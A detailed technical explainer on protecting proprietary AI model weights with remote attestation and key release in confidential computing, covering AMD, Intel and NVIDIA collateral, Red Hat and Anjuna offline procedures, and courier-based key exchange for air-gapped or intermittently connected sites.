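# Attestation and key release for AI model weights at air-gapped and intermittently connected sites

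## How attestation and key release work at a connected site

Attestation-based key release lets an AI developer run a model on computers that someone else controls without handing over a readable copy. The developer encrypts the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run the model) and ships the encrypted files to the site without the decryption key. A service called a key broker sends the key only after the machine has proved which hardware, firmware and software it is running. The proof is a report, called evidence, that the processor signs with its own key. Producing and checking this evidence from a distance is called remote attestation.

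The machine must also be able to use the key without its administrator seeing it. Recent server processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the administrator should not be able to read. A virtual machine that runs inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine; AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs also have a confidential mode. A large model needs both a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in confidential mode, because the GPU does most of the computing.

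### Why a developer would send out its weights

A developer that serves its model from its own cloud keeps the weights, but its customers have to send their data out. With open weights, customers can run the model on their own premises, but the developer permanently gives up control of it. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference architecture for proprietary models presents confidential computing as protection for both the developer and the customer. It also cites commercial reasons, since customers with heavy use want predictable costs and less dependence on metered access to someone else's service.

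NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells the GPUs, but model developers have begun shipping models this way. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers at customers' sites, using confidential computing, and that models from SpaceXAI would follow. According to Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World*, the Google models are Gemini 3 Flash.

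### The adversary

The adversary is the site operator (the organisation that possesses and runs the machines) or an intruder who has gained the operator's powers. Either has full administrative rights over the host operating system, storage, network and hypervisor (the software that starts and schedules virtual machines), and can physically open the server and attach equipment. The adversary wants a readable copy of the weights or of the key that decrypts them. Even if the customer is honest, a developer has to plan for the customer's least reliable administrator and for anyone who breaks into the customer's network.

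AMD designed SEV-SNP against much the same opponent. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, listed what a hostile host might do: replay the guest's memory, inject events, attach a device that reads memory directly, misconfigure the platform, or start the guest from an altered image. AMD relies on the host only for availability. A site operator can always shut the guest down, which loses the developer some revenue but doesn't expose its secrets.

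NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre. It excludes side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) and physical attacks. The physical exclusion matters more at a customer's site than in a public cloud, because the customer is the suspected attacker and can keep the server in its own rack for as long as it likes. Attestation and key release protect against misuse of administrative access, but whether they also protect against physical attacks depends on how well the chips resist someone who has possession of them. NVIDIA also excludes flaws in the approved software itself. Attestation can show that a machine runs the inference server the developer approved, but that server may still have a bug that leaks memory.

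### The roles in RFC 9334

Engineers describe such schemes in the vocabulary of RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as an informational document, so it is not binding. The RFC defines each role by what it produces and consumes, regardless of whose chips are used. In one of its examples, which matches the case here, a manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves", and releases the model or its key only to a device that passes attestation.

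| Role | What it does | Who fills it when a model starts |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential virtual machine, together with the GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's signing key, usually with a certificate | AMD or Intel for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The vendors for their firmware and drivers, the developer for the virtual machine's image |
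| Verifier | Checks the evidence against endorsements and reference values, and issues a result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key broker |

A measurement, in this vocabulary, is usually a cryptographic hash of a piece of code or configuration, which changes if the code changes.

The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy. The verifier's owner decides what counts as good evidence, and the relying party's owner decides what a good result entitles the attester to. Birkholz and colleagues make a related distinction between trustworthiness, a quality of a system, and trust, a choice somebody makes about that system. For example, a verifier may find that a chip is genuine and its firmware is current, but the developer may still refuse to release the key because the customer's contract has ended.

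An organisation can hold several roles or share a role with others. The architecture therefore allows a verifier at the developer's office, at a vendor, or in the customer's server room, but it does not specify who should control the keys.

### The parties in NVIDIA's reference architecture

A real deployment has to assign these functions to particular organisations. NVIDIA's reference design, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (last updated in June 2026), does this by naming seven parties and stating what each controls and what each must not get.

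| Party | Controls | Must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | Weights, virtual-machine image, encryption, key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, data handling, retention | Readable weights, model keys, model internals |
| Platform operator | Host, firmware updates, launch of the virtual machine, network, storage | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
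| Confidential-computing software provider | Attestation client, measurement tools, start-up code of the image | Production model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | Gateway, application logic, handling of prompts | Model keys, readable weights |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-release policy, configuration of the key store | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
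| End user | Prompts, files and other inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

At a self-hosted site, the site operator is normally both the enterprise data owner and the platform operator, although a server maker or contractor may run the platform on its behalf.

Most of the developer's protection depends on the key-release authority. NVIDIA says its design does not stop a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. Anyone who can edit the reference values can register a tampered image as approved, and the broker will then release the key under its normal rules.

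NVIDIA leaves open who fills this role. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads its keys and policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a build that uses products from the security company Fortanix and can run as a hosted service or under the customer's management. In both cases, NVIDIA gives the developer control of the model-key policy and the customer control of infrastructure and availability. When the customer manages the system, however, its staff administer the policy that the developer wrote, so the developer does not enforce it itself.

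### One model start, step by step

Before any key can be released, the developer builds and signs a virtual-machine image that holds the inference server (the program that runs the model), an attestation client and little else, with remote login switched off. The developer also encrypts the weights under a data key and registers the image's digest with the reference-value service. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* makes this registration a condition of production key release. The site operator configures the firmware and the host, puts the GPU into confidential mode and launches the image.

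**Measurement.** While the image loads, AMD's security processor, a separate controller on the chip, folds every page of memory into a running hash. Powell gives the rule, slightly simplified, as

LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

where LD is the launch digest and ‖ means that the items stand end to end. One altered byte on any page gives a different final digest. The acceptance tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* accordingly require a refusal if the virtual firmware, the number or type of virtual processors, the kernel, the disk image or the launch policy departs from the approved build.

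The measurement need not include the weights. Confidential Containers, an open-source project that applies the same method to packaged software, makes an equivalent choice. It measures the software that will hold the key and protects everything else with encryption or signatures. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* explains that hashing many gigabytes would slow every start and tie each virtual-machine image to a single workload.

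**Challenge.** The virtual machine asks the broker for the data key, and the broker replies with a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. (In NVIDIA's design for self-hosted virtual machines, the verifier issues the nonce, which serves the same purpose.) The evidence must include this number, so a site operator cannot replay old evidence from when the machine was still running approved software.

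**Binding.** The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair inside its protected memory and hashes the public key together with the nonce. A SHA-512 hash exactly fills REPORT_DATA, a 64-byte field that AMD's firmware copies into the signed report without interpreting it. Without this binding, the site operator could forward a genuine report from an honest virtual machine, attach its own public key, and receive the data key in a form it could decrypt.

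The virtual machine requests a report from the security processor through the hypervisor. Because the hypervisor may be hostile, the virtual machine and the security processor encrypt their messages with a key they have shared since the virtual machine launched. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware, so a chip that reports different firmware versions signs with a different key and needs a different certificate. Intel's processors produce a comparable signed report, called a quote.

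The GPU also produces its own evidence. According to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, the driver passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements of the driver and of the GPU's built-in firmware. Under RFC 9334, the server would be a composite device, in which a lead attester, here the virtual machine, collects the other attesters' evidence and sends it all on together. According to Intel, a GPU's protected mode relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data that flows between them. A good GPU report therefore gives the developer little assurance without a good CPU report from the same server.

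The broker forwards the bundle to the verifier. The verifier follows the certificates from each signing key up to the vendor's root and checks revocation data for any certificates the vendor has withdrawn. It checks that the bundle contains the nonce and the hash of the temporary public key. It also compares the launch digest with the developer's registered value, and the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

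AMD's report has several firmware version fields. Powell identifies the committed version, below which the platform cannot roll back, as the one to check against known vulnerabilities. The report also shows whether the virtual machine's policy allows debugging commands, and a cautious developer will refuse a machine whose policy allows them.

Some verifiers pass part of this work to the vendors. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a flow for Confidential Containers in which the attestation service can forward evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) or Intel Trust Authority, both verifiers hosted by the vendors.

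**Release.** If the evidence passes, the virtual machine receives a signed token and sends it to the broker with its request for the key. The broker then applies the key-release policy. Trustee, the verifier and broker of the Confidential Containers project, by default denies any request without valid TEE evidence, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. If the policy allows it, the broker fetches the data key from its store and wraps (encrypts) it to the temporary public key. In the message format that Ortiz presented for this protocol, the virtual machine sends that public key with its evidence, and the broker replies with an encrypted package. The private key that opens the package has never left protected memory, so the hypervisor and the network that carry the package cannot read it.

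**Decryption.** The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights from a registry or a local disk and decrypts them inside its protected memory. The GPU cannot read that memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights again to send them to the GPU. On the B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, NVIDIA stages these encrypted transfers in what it calls a bounce buffer. The GPU decrypts the weights, and the inference server begins to accept requests.

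From then on the model runs without the broker. The weights stay in memory until the virtual machine stops, and a restart repeats the sequence with a new nonce and key pair. If the developer disables a key, NVIDIA's acceptance tests require the model to fail during boot or startup, but no step in the sequence affects a copy that is already running.

### The outside connections, and what fails without them

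The number of outside links a site needs depends on where the verifier runs. If the developer or a hosted service runs it, the site needs a link to the broker and perhaps to a registry, and the verifier reaches the vendors over its own connection. If the verifier runs at the site, the site has to provide the connection to every vendor service the verifier uses.

To check an AMD processor, the verifier needs AMD's Key Distribution Service. According to a page on the IETF's wiki, this service supplies the certificate for a particular chip at a particular firmware level, the certificate chain up to AMD's root, and a revocation list. Intel's counterpart is the Provisioning Certification Service. NVIDIA's terms of use name three attestation services: the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service, and the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service.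 A RIM is a signed file of approved measurements, and OCSP checks in real time whether a certificate has been revoked.

| Service | What the start takes from it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Key Distribution Service | Chip certificate, certificate chain, revocation list | The verifier cannot tie the report to a genuine AMD chip, or cannot tell whether AMD has revoked a certificate |
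| Intel Provisioning Certification Service | The same for TDX machines, with firmware status | The same |
| Intel Trust Authority, if the verifier delegates to it | A finished verification result | No result, so no key |
| NVIDIA RIM service | Reference values for GPU driver and firmware | The verifier has nothing to compare the GPU's measurements with |
| NVIDIA OCSP | Revocation status of NVIDIA's certificates | The query times out and attestation fails |
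| NVIDIA NRAS, if the verifier delegates to it | A finished result for the GPU | No GPU result, unless a local verifier takes over |
| Developer's key broker | Nonce, decision, wrapped data key | No key |
| Registry | Encrypted weights and images | No new versions; encrypted files already on local disk remain usable |

The local verifier described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* compares measurements on the customer's machine but still calls the RIM and OCSP services over the internet. With AMD, the host can store the chip's certificates in advance and the virtual machine obtains them together with its report, so only the revocation list still has to come from outside.

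NVIDIA's acceptance tests require the system to fail closed, which means refusing the key whenever a check cannot finish. Startup stops before key release if the collateral (the vendors' certificates, reference values and revocation data) is expired or missing, or if the key store is down. As a result, a problem at a vendor's server can keep a healthy machine from restarting, even at a well-connected site. Failing open, which treats a missing answer as a good one, would be worse because the site operator controls the network and could defeat revocation by blocking a single address.

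Key release also depends on people, who are slower than servers. The platform operator may relaunch or replace a virtual machine in an emergency, but under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, a repair that changes a measured component stops key release until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. A site that updates its own firmware without warning can therefore lose access to its keys.

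A site with poor connections can obtain the vendors' data ahead of time. The vendors sign this data, so a copy on a disk is as authentic as a fresh download, and the only concern is that it may be out of date. NVIDIA tells operators to store GPU reference data beforehand for air-gapped deployments, and NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-premises cache for RIM and OCSP data. The broker's contribution can't be prepared in advance, because the nonce has to be new and the wrapped key opens only with a private key generated at that particular start. A person or system that holds the data key must therefore take part in every start, either from the developer's premises or from a device at the site.

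### Air-gapped and intermittently connected sites

An intermittently connected site has an outside link some of the time, on a schedule or unpredictably. One example is a research ship with an hour of satellite contact a day. While the link is up, the site can run the whole sequence as a connected site would and refresh its stored vendor data. A power cut empties the protected memory, so if the link is down when the system restarts, the model stays unavailable until contact returns, unless something at the site can release the key.

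An air-gapped site never has a network link to the outside. It receives data only on hand-carried media or through a one-way device, which physically cannot send data out. Vendor collateral can come in by either route, but evidence can leave only on hand-carried media. If the broker were outside the site, a courier would have to bring in the nonce on one disk, take out the evidence on another and bring in the wrapped key on a third. The virtual machine would have to stay powered on throughout to keep the temporary key it made at the start.

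## What a local verifier needs and how it reaches the site

A verifier inside the site can check evidence as soon as a machine produces it, so nobody has to carry the evidence out. The site then needs its own copy of the collateral that a connected verifier downloads. Much of this data is the same for every customer, and anyone with an internet connection can fetch it. Other items are specific to one chip, and the vendor can supply them only after receiving a description of that chip. A site whose only link is an inbound one-way device can't send these descriptions over the link, so either staff carry them out by hand or someone records them before the servers enter the building.

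### AMD: a certificate for each chip and firmware level

AMD's Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) signs SEV-SNP reports. The key changes with the chip's firmware, so each firmware update requires a new certificate. An intermediate signing key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. AMD publishes one certificate chain and one revocation list for each product line, so a site with both fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors needs two of each.

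Anjuna, a company that sells confidential-computing software, publishes a procedure for hosts without internet access. Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification* divides the work into three steps:

1. On the air-gapped host, a command writes a small descriptor file that identifies the certificates this host needs.
2. Staff copy the descriptor to a connected machine, where a second command downloads the VCEK certificate and the chain from AMD's Key Distribution Service.
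3. Staff carry both files back to the host, and a third command checks the chain against AMD's root key and installs it.

Because of that last check, a courier could lose or delay the files but could not alter a certificate unnoticed.

The descriptor must identify the chip and the firmware it runs to AMD's server. Red Hat's version 1.11 instructions for its own product have administrators assemble the same information by hand. They start a test virtual machine and read the version numbers of the boot loader, trusted-execution firmware, SNP firmware and microcode from its attestation report. They then append these to an address that already contains the product line and the chip's identifier.

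With this format, someone outside the site who has the chip identifiers on file and knows the version numbers of the coming firmware could request the next certificate before the site installs the update, so nothing would have to leave the site a second time. This would work only if AMD's server issues certificates for firmware that a chip has not yet run. Under Anjuna's procedure, the site instead repeats all three steps after each update.

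Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes a set-up in which staff download the revocation list on a connected machine and load it into the verifier, not the host. The verifier rejects a list that has expired, lacks a signature from AMD's root key, or is older than the one already in place. It rejects all evidence if it has no current list, and it does not fetch new lists itself, so somebody must bring one before the stored list expires. The product also has an emergency override that suspends revocation checking, so this protection depends on who administers the verifier.

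### Intel: registration first, then a cache

On an Intel machine, the processor produces a report about the virtual machine. A protected program on the same host, called the quoting enclave, checks that the report came from that host and signs it. The signed report, called a quote, goes to the verifier.

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* separates the data needed to produce a quote from the data needed to check it. The host needs a certificate for the platform's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which ties the quote to a genuine Intel platform. The verifier needs Intel's file on the status of the platform's firmware components, the identity of the approved quoting enclave, and revocation lists. Intel currently sets the verifier's files to expire 30 days after download, so the site must import new ones at least every 30 days.

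Intel does not allow production systems to request this data at the moment of use, even if they are online. Every customer must run a cache, and Intel offers an open-source one, the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS). An air-gapped site can therefore run the same software as a connected one, with the cache set to offline mode and filled from a file.

A platform must register with Intel before Intel issues it a PCK certificate. The processors in a server agree on a set of shared platform keys, and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) prepares a platform manifest, a file that describes all the processors and contains the shared keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them. Intel requires registration at the first boot, even for a server with one processor. The site must register again if it adds or swaps a processor, resets the platform keys,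 or loses the flash memory that holds them. Intel security updates that affect platform firmware outside the TDX module also require a new registration.

For a group of air-gapped servers, the site fills the cache as follows:

1. On each server, a retrieval tool writes the manifest and other platform data to a file.
2. Staff carry the files to a connected machine, where a second tool merges them and sends them to Intel under the customer's subscription key.
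3. Intel generates a PCK certificate for each platform, and the tool saves the certificates and the matching verification data in a single file.
4. Staff carry that file back and load it into the on-site cache.

The first step works only once for each set of platform keys, because the BIOS stops presenting the manifest after the tool has read it. If staff lose the manifest file, they have to reset the platform keys in the BIOS and register the server again as new. They may need the file later because, under this method, Intel does not keep the encrypted platform keys, and every later request for that platform's certificate must include the manifest. Intel also offers a direct method, in which it keeps the keys and later requests need only a platform identifier.

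The on-site cache needs the same care, including a backup. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on bare-metal servers* warns that nothing backs up the PCCS database automatically, and that an administrator without a backup has to reset the platform keys to obtain new manifests. A reset requires a reboot and a new registration. At an air-gapped site it also requires a trip out and back for every affected server, and the server's models can't restart in the meantime.

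The routine refresh is easier. If the connected machine keeps the files from the first round, it already has a record of the site's platforms, so the site only has to import new status files and revocation lists.

### NVIDIA: manifests and certificate status

A GPU supplies its certificate chain with its evidence, so the site does not have to fetch a certificate for each GPU. The verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and a way to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates involved.

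NVIDIA generates manifests of reference values (RIMs) as part of each build of the GPU driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. According to NVIDIA, the measurements that a verifier compares with these values cover the GPU's fixed hardware configuration, its firmware, its state during start-up and operation, and the microcode that the driver loads. A site needs one manifest for each driver version and one for each VBIOS version it runs, however many GPUs use them.

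The GPU driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so it is part of the image the processor measures. Red Hat's ready-made start-up image for GPU workloads, for example, contains driver version 580.105.08. A site that changes the driver needs a new driver manifest from NVIDIA and a new launch digest from whoever builds the image.

NVIDIA says that hosting the manifests centrally spares customers from running their own repository and keeps the reference values outside environments that an attacker may have compromised. An air-gapped site loses both advantages because it has to keep a local copy. NVIDIA's signature doesn't stop an administrator from deleting that copy or blocking a newer one.

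Certificate status is harder to import, because a verifier normally gets it by querying NVIDIA's OCSP service in real time. A sample result from Intel's Trust Authority service (Intel, 2026) lists three certificate chains for each GPU: one for the key that signed the GPU's report, one for the driver manifest and one for the VBIOS manifest. For each chain, the result records that the status was good and that the nonce in the OCSP response matched. The verifier chooses this nonce for its own query, so a response downloaded in advance can't contain it. Offline use therefore requires either a verifier that skips the nonce comparison or an on-site service that signs fresh responses with a key the verifier accepts.

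NVIDIA's "local verifier" still needs the company's manifest and OCSP services, so the name can mislead a buyer. Intel describes the same limit for the local GPU option of Trust Authority. A component on the customer's side replaces the call to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, but NVIDIA still supplies all the manifests and OCSP answers. The option makes startup less dependent on the availability of NVIDIA's verification service, which is useful at a connected site but insufficient at an air-gapped one.

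The software is a lesser obstacle. NVIDIA's example code passes the addresses of the manifest and OCSP services to the verifier as parameters, so an administrator could enter the address of a server inside the site. That server would have to supply valid answers.

Trust Outpost is NVIDIA's on-premises cache for this data. NVIDIA offers it by agreement for large deployments, sites with strict rules on where data may go, and air-gapped systems. NVIDIA's public description does not cover how data enters the cache at a site with no link, how long a cached OCSP response stays valid, how the product handles the nonce, or whether the site has to send out a list of its GPUs first. A developer that wants to rely on Trust Outpost has to get these answers from NVIDIA under contract, and outsiders can't check them.

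All three vendors learn something about the site's hardware from these exchanges. AMD receives chip identifiers, Intel receives platform manifests, and NVIDIA states that it collects IP addresses and device certificates that identify individual GPUs. If staff make the requests from an office elsewhere, the vendor doesn't see the site's own network address but can still count the machines. Some operators of air-gapped sites, such as defence agencies, may consider even that count sensitive.

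### Red Hat's disconnected procedure

Red Hat sells a supported build of the Trustee verifier and key broker for its OpenShift platform and documents how to install it without internet access. Its public instructions turn more of the import work into a procedure for some chips than for others, and Red Hat has barely started on GPUs.

The version 1.11 procedure starts from an OpenShift cluster whose administrators have copied Red Hat's software catalogue to a local mirror. They install Trustee and create its certificates, then download a VCEK certificate for each AMD server and store it with the verifier. For Intel, they create a configuration file that sets Intel's own internet service as the source of collateral, but a disconnected verifier can't reach that service.

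The error seems to have come from the instructions for connected sites. In Red Hat's *Rework 7.13.3. Configuring PCCS for TDX*, a request to correct the documentation, the text tells users to configure Trustee for the caching service, but the example beneath it gives Intel's internet address. According to Red Hat's *Add option to provide TDX specific configuration*, developers made this setting adjustable so that users could point it to a local cache. An administrator at an air-gapped site could therefore enter the address of a PCCS that staff have filled offline, although the 1.11 procedure has no step for this.

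Version 1.12 removes the faulty setting from the disconnected instructions without replacing it. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* lists both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as supported, but its only collateral step is for AMD's VCEK certificates. Red Hat covers Intel's caching service in its separate 1.12 guide to running the workloads, which requires the server hosting the cache to have internet access.

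The AMD step also assumes a connection. A script runs a tool on each server that downloads the certificate from AMD directly to that server. This works if staff prepare the cluster before disconnecting it. In a permanently air-gapped cluster, an administrator would have to use only the first half of the script, which prints the certificate's address, and download the file on a connected machine. The tool comes from a public software registry, so the site has to mirror that as well.

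The 1.12 chapter has two more gaps that matter for protecting model weights. It does not include importing AMD's revocation list, so an administrator who follows it brings in no revocation data for the processors. It also has no step for NVIDIA's manifests or certificate status. The chapter of the same title in the guide for connected clusters, Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, has Trustee forward GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service by default. In the disconnected version, Trustee creates a policy file for GPU attestation, but the administrator receives no data to satisfy it.

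In version 1.12, Trustee starts with an empty list of reference values, and the administrator generates the expected measurements with another Red Hat tool. For a proprietary model, the developer would supply the values for its own image. The sample key-release policy in version 1.11 allows every request by default, so a site that copied it unchanged would release secrets even if the verifier had not approved the evidence.

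Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Technology Previews* lists disconnected installation, GPU support and Intel attestation on bare-metal servers as previews in version 1.12, which means that Red Hat does not recommend them for production. Red Hat has since announced in its summary of new features that Trustee 1.2 extends disconnected attestation to Intel TDX. *OpenShift Sandboxed Containers 1.13* again includes a separate guide for disconnected bare-metal servers. Current releases may therefore have closed the Intel gap, but the announcement does not show the same for GPUs.

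### Evidence that brings its own checking code

A site also has to import the verifier software and keep it up to date. Each type of chip has its own evidence format, and Trustee contains 11 modules to read them. A site that buys a new generation of processors may need a new release of the verifier to check them.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes shipping the checking code with the evidence. The attesting machine names a small program, in the portable WebAssembly format, that can read its evidence. The verifier takes this program from its own cache, the request or a software registry, and runs it in a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the verifier and limits how much it may compute. The program checks the evidence and returns a list of claims, and the verifier compares these with its policy and signs the result.

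A dishonest machine could name a program that approves everything. To prevent this, the verifier computes the program's hash itself and records it in the result, along with the signer's public key. The evidence can supply the code, but an administrator must already have listed that hash or signer as acceptable in the policy. If the policy lists exact hashes, the administrator must update it for every new version of the program. If it lists a signer, an old version with a known flaw stays acceptable until its signature expires or the signer revokes it, so the site again depends on accurate time and fresh revocation data.

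Some features of the design suit an air-gapped site well. The attesting machine can attach certificates and other collateral to its request, and the verifier runs programs from unknown signers without network access. The design slowed verification only slightly in tests by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues. Once the program was in the cache, checking Intel evidence took about as long as with Trustee's existing modules. Checking AMD evidence took less than 3 milliseconds longer when the verifier's host did the cryptography.

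Even when the attesting machine attaches the collateral to its request, somebody still has to carry a chip description to AMD or Intel and bring the certificate back. The file then goes to the attesting machine instead of the verifier. The site does not have to upgrade the verifier when it adopts new hardware, because a signed program and a policy change are enough.

TrustMee's prototype has programs for AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel's older SGX, and for two kinds of software evidence. It has none for GPUs, where the import problem is worst. The design also assumes that the adversary does not control the verifier, which a developer can't be sure of when the customer's staff run it. For model weights, TrustMee would make verifiers easier to maintain, but the site would still need a way to get NVIDIA's certificate status.

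### An import list for eight servers

Consider an air-gapped site with eight identical servers. Each has two AMD processors from one product line and eight NVIDIA GPUs, which makes 16 processors and 64 GPUs in all. Every GPU has the same VBIOS version, and every confidential virtual machine uses the same image, driver and number of virtual processors. Before the first model can start, staff have to bring in the following:

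| Item | Supplier | Number | What has to leave the site first |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCEK certificates | AMD | 8 | A description of the chip in each server |
| Certificate chain up to AMD's root key | AMD | 1 | Only the name of the product line |
| Revocation list | AMD | 1 | Only the name of the product line |
| Driver manifest | NVIDIA | 1 | Only the driver version |
| VBIOS manifest | NVIDIA | 1 | Only the VBIOS version |
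| Certificate status | NVIDIA | Answers for 66 chains | Details of the certificates of all 64 GPUs |
| Launch digest and approved firmware versions | Developer | 1 set | The servers' configuration |
| Verifier policy and key-release policy | Developer | 1 set | Nothing |
| Virtual-machine image and encrypted weights | Developer | 1 of each | Nothing |
| Verifier software, with the vendors' root certificates | Software supplier | 1 | Nothing |

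The site may need one VCEK certificate per processor rather than one per server. Anjuna and Red Hat both fetch one certificate per host, but neither procedure mentions servers with two processors. If each processor signs reports with its own key, the site needs 16 certificates. Staff can check this before they cut the link by starting virtual machines on both processors of one server and comparing the chip identifiers in their reports.

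The 66 chains are one for each of the 64 GPUs and one for each of the two manifests. A verifier that treats every GPU separately, as in Intel's sample result, makes 192 chain checks for the whole site because it checks the same two manifest chains again for each GPU. A chain contains several certificates, so there may be more than 66 OCSP answers. This row is the only one that staff can't complete with a published procedure, since it depends on Trust Outpost or on a verifier that accepts stored answers.

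With Intel processors, the site would send out eight platform manifests and receive eight PCK certificates, along with the firmware status file, the identity of the quoting enclave and the revocation lists. One manifest covers every processor in a server, so a two-processor server would still need only one.

Suppose AMD publishes new processor firmware and the site installs it on all eight servers. The chips then sign with new keys, so staff need eight new VCEK certificates, one for each updated server. If the developer's policy lists exact firmware versions, the developer also has to send a new list of approved versions. AMD's certificate chain and revocation list don't change, and neither do any of NVIDIA's files.

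The timing of certificate deliveries matters more than their volume. A firmware update that restarts a server stops its model until the new certificate arrives. Red Hat's version 1.12 layout complicates the update because it stores each certificate under the chip's identifier without the firmware version. Each certificate works only with its own firmware version, so staff have to replace the file and update the firmware together. A careful administrator would update one server at a time so that the others keep serving the model.

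Some weeks later, a GPU fails and a technician installs a spare of the same model. If the spare has the same VBIOS version as the old one, both manifests still apply. The spare has its own certificate chain, and the site needs NVIDIA's status answers for that chain. If the spare came from a later production batch with newer VBIOS, the site also needs the matching manifest and the status of the certificate that signed it. Nothing changes on AMD's side. The other seven GPUs in the server are unaffected, but a model that needs all eight can't run until the site verifies the spare.

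A site can avoid most of that wait by preparing its spares. Staff would install each spare GPU once, read its certificate chain and VBIOS version, and include both in the next regular request to NVIDIA. The spare's manifest and certificate status would then already be in the cache when the spare was needed, though staff would have to keep renewing the status while the spare was in storage.

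## The developer keeps the key broker and the site must make contact

Starting a model requires the data key, and the developer is the obvious party to hold it. In this arrangement, the developer runs the key broker and the verifier on its own premises. The site must contact them whenever it starts a model or renews a lease (permission to use a key for a limited time).

### Why the developer should decide

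The developer has the strongest reason to refuse doubtful attestation evidence because it bears most of the loss if the weights leak and can't reverse it. A customer whose model is down has a reason to accept such evidence. Red Hat warns that anyone who controls an attestation service can falsely vouch for a machine, and that anyone who controls the key service can use the keys. It names possible culprits such as the service's employees, a government and an intruder. Red Hat advises keeping both services in an environment that their user fully trusts and controls. The customer's server room doesn't meet that standard for a developer that regards the site operator as a possible thief.

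Running the broker also gives the developer a remedy that doesn't need the site's cooperation. The operator can block a shutdown command as it crosses the site's network, but can't produce a key that the developer hasn't sent. A developer that learns of misuse, or of a new flaw in a processor's firmware, can change one policy and refuse the next key request from every affected site. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies the same reasoning to chips. Because no "off" signal can reliably reach a shielded, disconnected chip, the paper proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it has recently received authorisation.

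Refusing to release the key can't recall weights that someone has already copied in readable form. It also doesn't stop a running model before its next restart, unless something inside the machine enforces the lease.

This arrangement also removes most of the import work, because the developer's verifier can query AMD and NVIDIA over its own connection. A site with Intel processors still has to register its servers.

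### A link that opens for each start or renewal

The site needs only outbound network connections. In NVIDIA's configuration template, the virtual machine connects to the key broker and the registry and has no general internet access. The developer's broker must accept incoming connections.

The exchange is small. AMD's report takes a little over one kilobyte. If the processor's report and certificates come to 4 kilobytes, and those for each GPU come to a generous 16, a server with eight GPUs sends 132 kilobytes. Encoding this as text adds a third, which makes 176 kilobytes. With the nonce, the wrapped key and the connection's overhead, the total should stay below 200.

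Renewing one server's lease takes about 25 seconds over a slow satellite link of 64 kilobits per second. Eight such servers would need less than four minutes, so a research ship with an hour of contact a day could renew every lease and have most of the hour left. Renewals are therefore limited by how often the link opens rather than by its speed. Sending 500 gigabytes of encrypted weights over the same link would take almost two years, so the weights have to arrive on disk.

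### Carrying the exchange by hand

A site without a link can exchange the same messages on disks. If it keeps a stock of nonces, the courier doesn't have to bring one in for each start. Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, a draft IETF standard, allow a verifier to supply a nonce before a machine reboots and to look for it in the evidence that the machine collects afterwards. A developer could leave a batch of single-use nonces at the site, and each start would then proceed as follows:

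1. The virtual machine takes an unused nonce and creates a temporary key pair in its protected memory.
2. It hashes the nonce and the public key into its evidence and writes the evidence and the public key to a disk.
3. A courier takes the disk to the developer, or to a connected machine that can forward the files.
4. The developer checks the evidence, marks the nonce as used, and wraps the data key to the temporary public key.
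5. The courier brings back the wrapped key, and the virtual machine opens it.

The developer doesn't need to trust the courier, because the signature and the hash expose any change to the evidence or the public key. The reply opens only on the machine that produced the evidence, so a thief can't use a copy, and a courier who loses the reply can collect another.

That restriction comes from the temporary private key, which a power cut erases. The wrapped key on the courier's disk is then useless, even to the same server running the same image, and the site has to begin again with a new nonce and another trip.

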